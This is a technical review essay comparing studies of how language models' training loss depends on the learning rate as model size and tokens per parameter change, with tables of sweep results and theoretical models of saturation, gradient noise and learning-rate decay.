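- **Weight decay:** Keeping weight decay independent of the learning rate lowered sensitivity. For the common form, where a higher learning rate also strengthens the decay, the team set the decay strength to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, each parameter then loses 0.01 percent of its value per step. At 0.3 it loses 3 percent, enough to halve it in about 23 steps if no gradient pushes back.
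- **Batch size:** Doubling or quadrupling the batch size, with the number of tokens held fixed, made no meaningful difference.
- **µP:** This parameterization kept the optimal learning rate steady as models grew, as its designers intended. It did not lower the loss or the sensitivity, and models still needed qk-layernorm at high learning rates.

With µP, then, the best learning rate carried over from small models to large ones, but the penalty for missing it did not.

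Some of the rise in sensitivity may come from a default setting that doesn't suit large models. AdamW divides the average gradient by the typical gradient size plus ε, a small number that prevents division by zero. ε is usually 10⁻⁸. The team found that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and that they had fallen to about 10⁻⁸ in the largest model at the highest learning rate. If a steady gradient equals ε, the update is half as large as it should be.

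Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. The main sweeps used the default ε at every model size. The largest models may therefore have done worse at high learning rates partly because of ε, which a developer could change without changing the learning rate.

### Size and convergence change together

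Giving every model 13.1 billion tokens means giving the smallest models far more training for their size.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Relative to the compute-optimal ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 5,500 | 270 times |
| 10 million | 1,300 | 66 times |
| 1.2 billion | 11 | 0.55 times |
| 4.8 billion | 2.7 | 0.14 times |

Wortsman and colleagues leave the input and output layers out of their parameter counts, which exaggerates the ratio of tokens to parameters for the smallest model. That model is 256 wide and has a vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, so the two layers add about 16 million parameters. Counting them lowers the ratio from 5,500 to about 700, which is still 35 times the compute-optimal ratio.

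With this token budget, a model with about 655 million parameters gets 20 tokens per parameter. Much smaller models trained far past the compute-optimal point, and the largest models stopped short of it. When sensitivity to the learning rate rises with model size, the cause could therefore be the extra parameters or, as Porian and colleagues later conjectured, having fewer tokens per parameter.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, for example, a tiny model may still get close to the lowest loss it can reach, while training may end before a model with 1.2 billion parameters gets close to its own. Wortsman's team did try halving and doubling the number of training steps, but this had little effect on the curves.

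This objection applies less to the evidence on attention logits. The team measured the logits after 2,000 of the 100,000 steps, while the learning rate was still at 40 percent of its peak. The larger models already had larger logits by then, so the remaining 98 percent of training could not have caused the difference. Long training may explain why small models end at similar losses across many learning rates, but not why attention becomes unstable at lower learning rates in larger models.

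The design therefore gives strong evidence that small models trained at higher learning rates can reproduce large models' failures, because the same symptoms appear and the remedies from large models work. However, Chen and colleagues, who also raised the learning rate to provoke instability, caution that their findings may not fully transfer to failures in large models at normal rates. The design gives much weaker evidence about how steeply the loss rises around the optimum, because the effects of size and convergence are hard to separate there.

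### Stability limits in later studies

If larger models diverge at lower learning rates only because of the fixed token budget, the pattern should disappear when every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter. Srivastava and Kanan's sweeps can be used to test this. Their paper is mainly about LayerRoPE, a method that adjusts how strongly each layer reads from and writes to the rest of the network. To compare it fairly with existing designs, they swept the learning rate for each design at four sizes, from 58 million to 554 million parameters, and trained every model on 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal ratio.

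The existing designs still diverged at lower learning rates as they grew. The best learning rate also fell, from 0.016 to 0.004 for Pre-Norm and from 0.002 to about 0.00006 for Post-Norm. Pre-Norm normalizes the input to each block, as the models in the Google DeepMind study did. The stability limit can therefore fall with size even without a fixed token budget.

The result does not isolate the effect of size, though. At 80 tokens per parameter and the same batch size, the largest model took almost ten times as many steps as the smallest, so it had more time to become unstable. The researchers also stored weights in bfloat16 and used no weight decay or gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient), which left the models more prone to the slow drift of output logits. Rounding errors in the output logits did destabilize their runs with 1.3 billion parameters, and they had to resume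 from an earlier checkpoint, using higher precision for the logits.

The best learning rate did not decline for every design. For LayerRoPE, it moved between 0.032 and 0.064 with no downward trend, and the loss stayed nearly flat over a wide range of learning rates.

In the same study, the capped average for Pre-Norm rises from 0.46 at 58 million parameters to 1.07 at 368 million and 1.16 at 1.3 billion. This fits the original trend, but the rise may not be due to size alone. The larger models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter (about 80, 21 and 10 for the three sizes, by my calculation), so size and convergence again changed together. The range of learning rates and the length of warm-up changed too.

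The length of the warm-up may have greatly affected which learning rates were stable. With 1,000 steps of warm-up, the highest learning rate at which the 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model trained stably was 0.0005. In the main comparison, the same model trained at 0.002 with about 80,000 steps of warm-up, although it also had the more precise output logits for part of the run.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the stability limit to fall as models get wider. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple network trained by plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, with the same learning rate for all layers. They prove that very wide networks become unstable unless the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Under that rule, a network four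 times as wide can tolerate at most half the learning rate. The argument does not depend on how close the network is to convergence.

Near the best learning rate, the evidence supports the original trend less well. Ishikawa and colleagues trained GPT-style models of different widths for the same 10,000 steps. QK norm widened the range of learning rates that gave a low loss, as in the earlier work. But the slope of the flattest part of the loss curve did not consistently rise or fall with width.

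## Sweeps that give larger models more tokens

Porian and colleagues wanted to explain why two influential scaling laws disagreed about how to spend a compute budget, not to study sensitivity. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and token budget should grow at the same rate. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three choices in Kaplan's work: it left the output layer out of the compute count, its warm-up was too long for small models, and it used the same batch size and learning rate for models that needed different ones. They ran a sweep to find good settings for every model size, which they needed to correct the third choice.

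### Six models at 20 tokens per parameter

The six models ranged from 5 million to 221 million parameters. Each received 20 tokens per parameter, so the token budget rose from about 103 million for the smallest model to 4.4 billion for the largest. The text came from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages.

Besides the learning rate and the batch size, the team varied β₂, which sets the length of AdamW's running average of squared gradients. The average covers roughly the last 20 steps at β₂ = 0.95 and roughly the last 1,000 at 0.999. The team first used only 0.95 and got poor results with small batches. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so AdamW needs a longer average to get a reliable estimate of their size, which it uses to scale its updates. Adding 0.99 and 0.999 to the sweep fixed the problem.

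They report that sensitivity to both the learning rate and the batch size falls as models grow. They also saw more sensitivity in their plots of loss against learning rate than in those of Wortsman and colleagues, particularly for the smaller models. In one sentence of an appendix, they conjecture that this is because the earlier study's small models had converged at a wide range of learning rates.

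Porian and colleagues did not summarize the curves with a number, so the claim that sensitivity falls rests mainly on how the plots look. They also note that tuning lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at their smallest compute budgets and made little difference at their largest. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Before tuning, every model used the settings in the first row below. The other rows show the settings they recommended after the sweep.

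| | Learning rate | Batch size (sequences) | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, all sizes | 0.003 | 256 | 0.95 |
| Recommended for 5 million parameters | 0.013 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Recommended for 221 million parameters | 0.0038 | 256 | 0.95 |

The untuned settings were far from optimal for the smallest model but nearly optimal for the 221-million-parameter model, so tuning would have helped the larger model little even if it had been just as sensitive.

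Another of their estimates fits the trend somewhat better. For models above 15 million parameters trained on more than 10 tokens per parameter, the recommended settings came within 0.01 of the best loss. Individual tuning could lower the loss more for smaller models and shorter runs. This could mean that the smallest models are more sensitive, or that the recommended settings suit them less well.

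### The check at 901 million parameters

The best published numbers are for a model outside the sweep, the 901-million-parameter one whose losses at one batch size appeared earlier. The team trained it on about 16 tokens per parameter, trying the recommended learning rate of 0.0024 with a batch of 640 sequences and 12 other combinations of learning rate and batch size.

| Learning rate | Batch 160 | Batch 320 | Batch 640 | Batch 1,280 | Batch 2,560 |
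|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | | | 2.962 | | |
| 0.0012 | | 2.970 | 2.947 | 2.954 | |
| 0.0024 | 3.050 | 2.970 | 2.943 | 2.955 | 3.013 |
| 0.0048 | | 2.977 | 2.964 | 2.970 | |
| 0.0096 | | | 2.991 | | |

The recommended learning rate and batch size gave the lowest loss of the pairs tested. At a batch size of 640, the loss varies by only 0.048 over a 16-fold range of learning rates. It rises by 0.019 when the rate is four times too low and by 0.048 when it is four times too high. Batch size matters more, since a batch four times too small raises the loss by 0.107 and one four times too large raises it by 0.070.

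So a wrong learning rate raises this model's loss fairly little. But with the irreducible loss of 1.8 assumed earlier, making up for an excess loss of 0.048 would take about a third to a half more compute.

The numbers do not establish a trend, because there is no matching table for a small model. The learning rates also stop at 0.0096, far below the 0.03 to 0.3 range where Wortsman and colleagues saw many of their failures, so the numbers do not show where this model would diverge.

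A curvature estimated from three runs can be rough, as the other batch sizes show. The middle three learning rates give a curvature of 0.025 for a batch size of 640, as calculated earlier, but 0.014 for 1,280 and 0.007 for 320, each with a standard error of about 0.005. Someone comparing two model sizes could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of model size.

### The two designs side by side

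The token budget is the most obvious difference between the studies, but there are several others.

| | Wortsman and colleagues | Porian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the smallest model | 13.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Tokens for the largest model in the main sweep | 13.1 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Training steps | 100,000 | about 2,500 to 8,400 at the recommended batch sizes |
| Warm-up | 0.66 billion tokens, 5,000 steps | 5 million to 221 million tokens, about 130 to 420 steps |
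| Schedule after warm-up | cosine decay | probably constant |
| Batch size | 131,000 tokens | varied; 41,000 to 524,000 tokens recommended |
| Learning rates | 0.0003 to 0.3 | 0.0006 to 0.0096 in the 901-million-parameter check |
| Training text | C4 | RefinedWeb, perhaps with repetition |
| Layers left out of the parameter count | input and output | input only |
| Judgment of sensitivity | capped average and plots | plots |

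The smallest model in the earlier study trained on about 127 times as many tokens as the smallest model in the later study. Its warm-up alone used more than six times as many tokens as the later study's model used in its entire run.

Both studies used AdamW, qk-layernorm, z-loss with the same coefficient, and weight decay of the same strength, applied independently of the learning rate. Porian and colleagues took that form of weight decay from the earlier paper. These shared settings can't explain why the trends differ.

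**Counting parameters.** Porian and colleagues include the output layer when they count parameters, and Wortsman and colleagues leave it out. The choice matters most for very small models, because the output layer holds most of their parameters. Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 5.17 million parameters by their own count, but 4.84 million of them are in the output layer, which leaves 0.33 million by Wortsman and colleagues' count. Its 20 tokens per parameter therefore become about 310, while the ratio for the 221-million-parameter model rises only from 20 to 25. If the smaller count is the better guide to convergence, Porian and colleagues' smallest models were the closest to converging, and the conjecture would predict that they were less sensitive. They looked more sensitive, so the difference in counting makes the disagreement slightly harder to explain.

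The difference in measure and range could produce opposite trends even if convergence had no effect. As explained earlier, the capped average can rise with model size even while the curve gets flatter around the optimum, and both studies would then be right about different parts of the curve. However, Porian and colleagues compared the plots directly, so the average doesn't explain the steeper curves they saw for small models.

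Porian and colleagues' small models may have been unusually sensitive to the learning rate, rather than Wortsman and colleagues' small models unusually robust. A 5-million-parameter model takes about 2,500 steps with a batch of 20 sequences. With a batch of 256, it takes fewer than 200, which leaves little time to make up for a low learning rate or recover from a high one. Warm-up takes up 5 percent of training in both studies, but that is only about 130 steps for Porian and colleagues' smallest model, compared with 5,000 for Wortsman and colleagues'.

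A short warm-up matters mostly at high learning rates. Porian and colleagues tried warm-ups of 27 million to 430 million tokens on a 108-million-parameter model at its recommended settings, and the final loss stayed between 3.528 and 3.546. Wortsman and colleagues found that a longer warm-up lowered sensitivity to the learning rate, but most clearly in large models, so a short warm-up explains at most part of why small models are fragile.

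Weight decay also removes more of the starting weights in a longer run. At full strength, it removes 0.01 percent of each weight per step in both studies. Over Wortsman and colleagues' 100,000 steps, this removes more than 99 percent of the starting weights, even though the decay weakens along the cosine schedule. Over 2,500 steps, it removes about 22 percent. How much an update changes a layer depends on the size of the layer's existing weights, so the learning rate may matter more in a run too short for decay to remove most of the starting weights. This effect would depend on the length of training but would not require the loss to reach a floor.

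Porian and colleagues held the learning rate constant after warm-up in their tuned main runs. The sweep very likely did the same, because they used the training loss partway through each sweep run to estimate the best settings for shorter runs, which would make little sense if a decay were still to come. Filatov's team found that adding a decay made models slightly more sensitive to the learning rate, if anything. One would expect the opposite, because a high constant rate keeps the parameters jumping around until the end, which should raise the loss more than the same peak rate followed by a decay. The schedule could therefore make the curves steeper or flatter, but there is no evidence that it reverses the trend with model size.

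A software problem may have repeated some of the sweep's training text up to ten times. Porian and colleagues think this had little or no effect because such small models are unlikely to memorize their data. If they did, it would probably hurt the larger models most, mainly at the learning rates that fit the training text best. That would flatten their curves and mimic the reported trend. This seems very unlikely for a model with 221 million parameters that saw at least 440 million distinct tokens. The change from C4 to RefinedWeb is an even less likely cause, since both are large collections of web text.

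The range of learning rates and the small number of steps are therefore the most plausible explanations that do not depend on convergence. Neither study was designed to separate their effects from that of the token budget.

The two trends need not contradict each other at all. Suppose that sensitivity depends on the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D as

S = k·N^a·D^(−b)

with a and b both positive. A fixed-budget design holds D constant, so S grows as N^a. A proportional design sets D = 20N, so S changes as N^(a−b), which falls with size whenever b is larger than a. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, a model ten times larger is 1.6 times as sensitive in a fixed-budget sweep and 0.63 times as sensitive in a proportional one.

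On this view, neither study measured the effect of size alone, and the conjecture is a reason to expect b to be positive. In the earlier study, halving or doubling the number of steps made no meaningful difference to sensitivity, which is evidence against a large b. However, that fourfold range is small next to the 127-fold gap between the smallest models.

### Random search over seven settings

*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and two researchers at Meta, is the largest later study to report falling sensitivity. They studied why scaling laws fitted to small models often fail, and concluded that the small models had usually been poorly tuned.

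Their main series has seven model sizes, doubling from about 4 million to 268 million parameters. Every model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, so the design is proportional. The team saved each run at eight evenly spaced points, then continued training from each point while decaying the learning rate. Each decay lasted a quarter as long as the training before it. One run therefore gave results for eight token budgets.

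They used random search rather than a grid, drawing new values for seven settings in each run: the learning rate, batch size, two AdamW averaging settings, warm-up, weight decay and one setting for how the model encodes word order. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. They did more than 800 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest.

The measure of sensitivity was the share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. That share was 7.9 percent for the model with 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent for the model with 134 million. With 128 runs, the larger model's share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot account for the rise.

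It is less clear what the rise means, partly because the threshold is wide. At about four and a half characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of roughly 0.3 in the per-token loss used so far, and every run in the 901-million-parameter check would fall well within it. The share therefore shows how much of the search space avoids a bad result, but it is little help in estimating how the loss changes when a developer misses the best learning rate by a factor of two.

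The search space also suited the larger models better. The team drew the batch size from the same seven values at every model size, from 64 to 4,096 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With a budget of 134 million tokens, the smallest model takes about 2,000 steps at the smallest batch size and only 32 at the largest. The 134-million-parameter model takes between about 1,000 and 65,000 steps. Nearly half of the smallest model's runs had at most 128 steps before the final decay, and hardly any learning rate could have made them train well. Part of the increase from 7.9 to 28.1 percent probably comes from this difference in step counts rather than from a flatter response to the learning rate.

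The study's most useful evidence for the disagreement comes from varying model size and training length separately. The team measured the gap between the best run and the run at the 25th percentile, which is small when a quarter of random configurations do nearly as well as the best. Training for longer narrowed the gap sharply for large models but only slightly for small ones. Enlarging the model narrowed it sharply when training was long but only slightly when training was short.

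If the conjecture is right, longer training should make a small model look much more robust. It helped only a little in these runs, but they stopped at 32 tokens per parameter, or 40 with the final decay, while Wortsman and colleagues' smallest models had hundreds or thousands. A small model could still become robust much later in training. These results also don't show the rise in sensitivity with model size found in the earlier study, since enlarging the model never widened the gap.

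### Fewer settings that matter

The same researchers estimated d in the ε^(d/2) rule described earlier, which is the number of independent directions in the space of settings that affect the loss near the optimum. They fitted d to the results at each size, and it fell from about two in the small models to one in the larger ones. Adding parameters clearly reduced it, while adding tokens had less effect.

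This means random search needs far fewer runs. According to their formula, if 100 runs are enough to get within a certain distance of the best loss when two directions matter, about 14 are enough when one does, and about 860 when three do.

But the learning rate may still matter after the number of directions drops from two to one. The remaining direction could consist largely of the learning rate, and the loss could rise along it just as steeply as before. A developer who has already fixed the other settings can't use the count to work out how much a wrong learning rate would raise the loss.

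The team also tried to describe the surface at all sizes with a single formula:

L = E + R(N, D)·(1 + Q)

where E is the irreducible loss, R is the reducible loss of a well-tuned model, and Q is a quadratic function of the settings. Q is a relative penalty, so Q = 0.05 means that the reducible loss is 5 percent higher than it needs to be. They fitted versions of the formula to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on larger ones. The table shows the mean squared error at 268 million parameters.

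| Version of the formula | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Optimum and relative curvature both fixed | 0.0100 |
| Optimum moves with scale | 0.0066 |
| Relative curvature changes with scale | 0.0108 |
| Both change | 0.0101 |

Predictions improved when the fit let the best settings change with scale, but got slightly worse when it let the relative curvature change. The researchers caution that the ranking of these versions depends on details such as the starting values of the fit, and no version predicted the surface well, so this is weak evidence that relative curvature stays constant.

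If Q does stay constant, the headline result means something different, because the whole loss surface shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss as models grow. More configurations then fall within the fixed threshold of 0.1 bits, even though the surface keeps its relative shape. But the share of compute that a bad setting wastes depends on Q, so a larger model could look less sensitive on every plot of loss while the same mistake wasted the same fraction of its compute.

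### Pre-norm and post-norm

How much sensitivity falls depends on the architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares pre-norm models, which normalize before each block, with post-norm models, which normalize after it, at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. It also draws the number of layers and attention heads at random, and gives post-norm about four times as many runs as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes because post-norm was harder to tune.

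As the pre-norm models grew, more of their runs ended near the best loss. The post-norm models showed only a slight shift in that direction, and many of their runs still clustered around a distinctly worse loss. The region where the quadratic description worked also grew more for pre-norm models. At the end of training, the researchers applied it to the best 8 percent of pre-norm runs at 4 million parameters and the best 50 percent at 134 million. For post-norm models, the share rose only from 7 to 10 percent.

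All of these models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, so increasing tokens in proportion to model size does not by itself make large models easy to tune. Srivastava and Kanan also found post-norm more fragile in their sweeps. *Small-Scale Experiments* suggests using the trend as a test. If a new architecture does not become less sensitive between two small sizes, its settings may not carry over to a large model.

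If small models really are more sensitive than large ones, a coarse sweep on a small proxy has a good chance of missing its optimum, although each extra run takes little compute. When the team drew only 4 or 16 configurations per size, the best losses were too scattered for the team to fit a usable scaling law. With 64 configurations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

### One curvature for four sizes

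A smaller sweep measures the loss near the best learning rate more directly. In *Dobb*, a paper about a new optimizer, Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) chose learning rates for their AdamW baselines by sweeping four GPT-2-style models and extrapolating to models with 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 million | 2.5 billion | 40 | 0.00125 to 0.02 |
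| 124 million | 4.9 billion | 40 | 0.00125 to 0.02 |
| 219 million | 7.4 billion | 34 | 0.0018 to 0.0071 |
| 354 million | 9.8 billion | 28 | 0.0018 to 0.0071 |

The token budget grew with the number of layers, so the design falls between a fixed and a proportional budget. Every run used a batch size of about 0.49 million tokens and a warm-up over the first tenth of training, followed by a cosine decay. Neighboring learning rates differed by a factor of √2, a much finer grid than Wortsman and colleagues' factor of about three.

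Fong and colleagues fitted a parabola to the five learning rates around the best run at each model size. They let the lowest loss differ between sizes and let the optimum follow a power law, but used one curvature for all four sizes. In the fit, a learning rate off by a factor of √2 raises the loss by about 0.002, and one off by a factor of two raises it by about 0.009. The residuals had a standard deviation of 0.003, the same as the variation between runs with different random seeds, so the data gave no reason to use a separate curvature for each size.

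This does not show that the curvature is constant. With noise of 0.003 per run, a curvature estimated from five runs on this grid has a standard error of about 35 percent of the fitted value. The 62-million-parameter model had a second seed, which reduces its error to about 25 percent. The difference between the smallest and largest models then has a standard error of more than 40 percent, so these runs could reliably detect a change only if the curvature nearly doubled or fell by most of its value.

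The shared curvature is H = 0.018, where H/2 is the loss added by missing the best learning rate by a factor of two. This agrees with the check at 901 million parameters, where Porian and colleagues' model gave between 0.016 and 0.025 at its recommended batch size, depending on how many runs go into the fit. The two studies used different data, schedules and batch sizes, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, these estimates show no large fall in curvature between 62 million and 901 million parameters. If curvature falls strongly with size, as Porian and colleagues' plots suggest, much of the change may happen in smaller models.

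If the absolute curvature were constant, missing the best learning rate would waste a larger share of compute as models grow. Fong and colleagues' AdamW models reached losses of 3.044 at 124 million parameters and 2.761 at 354 million. With an irreducible loss of 1.8 and the two scaling exponents used before, a learning rate off by a factor of two would waste the equivalent of 5 to 8 percent of the compute at the smaller size and 7 to 10 percent at the larger one. If the relative curvature were constant, the waste would stay the same and the absolute curvature would fall by about 23 percent between the two sizes, too small a change for this sweep to detect.

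## Theory of why longer training flattens the curve

Porian and colleagues did not derive their conjecture from theory, but some models of training that are simple enough to solve by hand contain three mechanisms that shape the curve of loss against learning rate. The first is saturation, which flattens the curve because a run with more steps than it needs reaches the lowest loss the model can achieve, even at a low learning rate. The second is duration, which flattens the curve because the part of the loss that depends on the learning rate shrinks as training continues. The third is instability, which limits how high the learning rate can go, and longer training does little to change that limit.

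### Saturation

Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is quadratic in the parameters:

L = L_floor + ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the distance from the minimum along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. (In this section λ does not stand for weight decay. It also differs from H, the curvature of the final loss as a function of the learning rate.) The gradient along direction i is λᵢxᵢ, so each step of plain gradient descent multiplies xᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. Over K steps, the excess loss in that direction shrinks by a factor of

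(1 − ηλᵢ)^(2K) ≈ exp(−2ηλᵢK)

where the approximation holds if ηλᵢ is small.

Suppose curvatures range from 0.01 to 1, and a run is acceptable if no more than 1 percent of the initial excess remains in any direction. The excess shrinks most slowly in the flattest direction, where exp(−0.02ηK) must be at most 0.01, so η must be at least about 230/K. η must also stay below 2, because at exactly 2 each step in the steepest direction lands as far past the minimum as it started before it.

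| Steps | Lowest acceptable rate | Highest acceptable rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 2 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 0.0023 | 2 | 870 |

The acceptable range of learning rates widens from about one order of magnitude to about three, which is as wide as Wortsman and colleagues' whole grid. All of the widening happens at the low end.

The best learning rate in this example is about 1.98, which meets the tolerance after roughly 115 steps. A run of 1,000 steps is 8.7 times as long, so it can meet the tolerance with a learning rate up to 8.7 times smaller than the best one. The same holds in general because the learning rate and the number of steps enter the exponent only as a product.

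The conjecture then becomes that a model's tolerance for low learning rates depends on how many times longer it trains than it needs to converge. If the tokens needed to converge grow in proportion to parameter count, this tolerance depends on tokens per parameter. In a sweep with a fixed token budget, a model with a tenth of the parameters would tolerate learning rates ten times lower.

*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* derives the same behavior exactly for a linear network with one trainable layer. In this network, the loss floor comes from the part of the targets that the network cannot fit. For long training, the curvature of the loss with respect to the learning rate, measured at the best learning rate, is proportional to K²q^(2K−2). Here K is the number of training steps, q = (λ₁ − λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λᵣ), and λ₁ and λᵣ are the largest and smallest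 curvatures of the loss with respect to the weights. In the paper's numerical example, these weight curvatures are 7, 4, 2 and 1, so q is 0.75. By this formula, going from 10 steps to 20 makes the learning-rate curve about 80 times flatter at its minimum.

But the distance from the floor shrinks even faster, by a factor of about 315, so the valley becomes four times steeper relative to that distance. A learning rate ten times too low still needs ten times as many steps to reach any given loss.

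### Duration

The calculation so far leaves out gradient noise, which punishes high learning rates well before they cause divergence. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, start from a classical argument that includes it. Suppose that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, that the parameters start at a distance x₀ from the minimum, and that the squared gradient is at most G² on average. One step then changes the expected squared distance from the minimum by at most −2η × (excess loss) + η²G². A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so adding up K steps gives

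average excess loss ≤ x₀²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2

The first term covers the ground that the parameters still have to cross, and it falls as the learning rate rises. The second comes from steps that are too large or point the wrong way. Writing a and b for the constants gives a simple model of the excess loss:

E(η) = a/(ηK) + bη

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate, η* = √(a/(bK)), and the excess loss there, E* = 2√(ab/K). If the learning rate is wrong by a factor r, the two terms become E*/(2r) and rE*/2, so the penalty is

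E(rη*) − E* = E* × ((r + 1/r)/2 − 1)

The penalty is a quarter of E* when the learning rate is too high or too low by a factor of two, and 1.125 times E* when it is off by a factor of four. Within about a factor of four of the optimum, the penalty is roughly quadratic in the logarithm of the learning rate, which agrees with the simple surfaces that Lourie and colleagues found near the optimum.

Quadrupling the number of steps halves E*, and therefore halves the penalty for any given r. This happens even if the model is not near a floor set by its size. Model size affects the penalty only if it changes a or b.

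Some evidence suggests that model size changes a and b little. For each model size that Hoffmann's team had trained, Bu and colleagues fitted the final loss as a constant plus c/√(tokens), where c corresponds to 2√(ab). From 74 million to 1.6 billion parameters, c stays within about 5 percent of 32,000. For larger models, c is higher and varies more, between 36,000 and 59,000. If the formula is right, a fixed-budget sweep should show nearly the same penalty at every size up to 1.6 billion parameters.

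As with saturation, a smaller penalty does not mean less waste. A learning rate wrong by a factor of two gives an excess of 1.25E*, which a well-tuned run would reach in 64 percent of the steps, so 36 percent of the steps are wasted however long the run is.

### A bound for optimizers closer to Adam

The convex argument covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, use a bound for optimizers whose steps have a fixed length. These include Muon and a method that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, a common stand-in for Adam. The bound limits the smallest gradient reached during training:

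Δ₀/(ηK) + 2ρσ/(α√B·K) + 2ρσ√(α/B) + Λη(7/2 + 2/α)

Δ₀ is how far the starting loss is above the lowest possible loss, σ is the gradient noise, B is the batch size, and Λ is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. α is the weight of the newest gradient in the running average, and ρ converts between two ways of measuring a gradient's size.

Only the first and last terms contain the learning rate, and together they have the form a/(ηK) + bη. With momentum (and so α) held fixed, the best learning rate is again proportional to K^(−1/2). At a token budget of T, a run takes K = T/B steps, so

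η* ∝ √(B/T)

This reproduces the square-root rule of thumb for batch size. As a small check, Shulgin and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer at constant learning rates. With a batch size of 32, the best rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens.

The third term is a floor set by noise, batch size and momentum, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of steps, K. In a long training run, the other terms shrink and every reasonable learning rate ends near this floor, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached the limit set by its size. Raising the momentum as training gets longer lowers the floor, but then the penalty for a wrong learning rate shrinks only as K^(−1/4), so halving the penalty takes 16 times as many steps.

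Another difference is that the penalty depends on the number of tokens in plain SGD, where a larger batch reduces the noise term, but on the number of steps in the fixed-length bound, where b does not depend on batch size. In Porian and colleagues' sweep, the largest model trained on 43 times as many tokens as the smallest but, at the recommended batch sizes, took only 3.4 times as many steps. The predicted fall in the penalty is 6.5-fold if it depends on tokens and 1.8-fold if it depends on steps.

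### When there is no smallest curvature

Saturation requires a smallest curvature, since otherwise some direction always remains unlearned. Theorists often assume instead that the curvatures follow a power law, with the jth largest proportional to j^(−β) for some β above 1. Each direction still converges exponentially, but a sum over many directions with ever smaller curvatures falls only as a power of the training length. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, show that for SGD at a constant rate the excess loss is then roughly

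M^(−sβ) + (ηK)^(−s) + ησ²/B

where M is the model size, measured as the number of features it can use, and s is larger for easier tasks. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, derive the same dependence on η and K.

The first term is the floor set by model size. With unlimited features, this floor is zero and training never saturates, so a learning rate ten times too low always leaves 10^s times as much unlearned, or twice as much if s = 0.3. With M features, the smallest curvature is about M^(−β), and the model approaches its floor only when ηK reaches about M^β. Since β is above 1, the training needed grows faster than the model. In this theory, larger models trained with the same number of tokens per parameter would be further from saturation, so that ratio is only an approximate guide to convergence.

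Before saturation, minimizing the sum of the last two terms gives a more general version of the duration formula. The best learning rate and the penalty both fall as K^(−s/(s+1)), and s also changes the shape of the valley.

| s | Best rate and penalty fall as | Cost of twice the best rate | Cost of half the best rate | Steps needed to halve the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K^(−0.50) | 25% of E* | 25% of E* | 4 times as many |
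| 0.5 | K^(−0.33) | 14% | 11% | 8 times |
| 0.3 | K^(−0.23) | 9% | 6% | 20 times |

When s is below 1, a learning rate that is too high raises the loss more than one that is too low by the same factor, even if training doesn't diverge. This is consistent with Kalra and Barkeshli's observation that loss rises more sharply above the optimum than below it.

### What learning-rate decay removes

The noise term is proportional to the learning rate only if the rate stays constant. In a direction with curvature λ, each step adds η²σ² to the variance of x and removes a fraction of about 2ηλ, where σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. The two balance when the variance is ησ²/(2λ), which adds ησ²/4 to the loss. The curvature cancels out, so doubling the learning rate doubles the loss from noise in every direction.

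Lowering the learning rate reduces new noise, while further steps erase old noise. In a direction with curvature λ, a share exp(−2λS) of the old noise survives, where S is the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. Suppose the rate falls linearly from 0.01 to zero over 1,000 steps, so that S = 5. A direction with a curvature of 1 then keeps less than 0.01 percent of its old noise, but one with a curvature of 0.01 keeps about 90 percent. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a lower rate adds less noise but slows both learning and the removal of earlier noise.

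Bordelon and Mori's formula gives the combined effect for power-law curvatures. If the schedule keeps its shape and decays fast enough at the end, the noise term changes from η to

η^(1/β) × K^(−(1−1/β))

With β = 2, doubling the peak rate raises the remaining noise by 41 percent instead of doubling it. Quadrupling the steps halves the noise at a given peak rate, whereas at a constant rate the noise would stay the same. Decay therefore flattens the curve at high peak rates, and does so more in longer runs.

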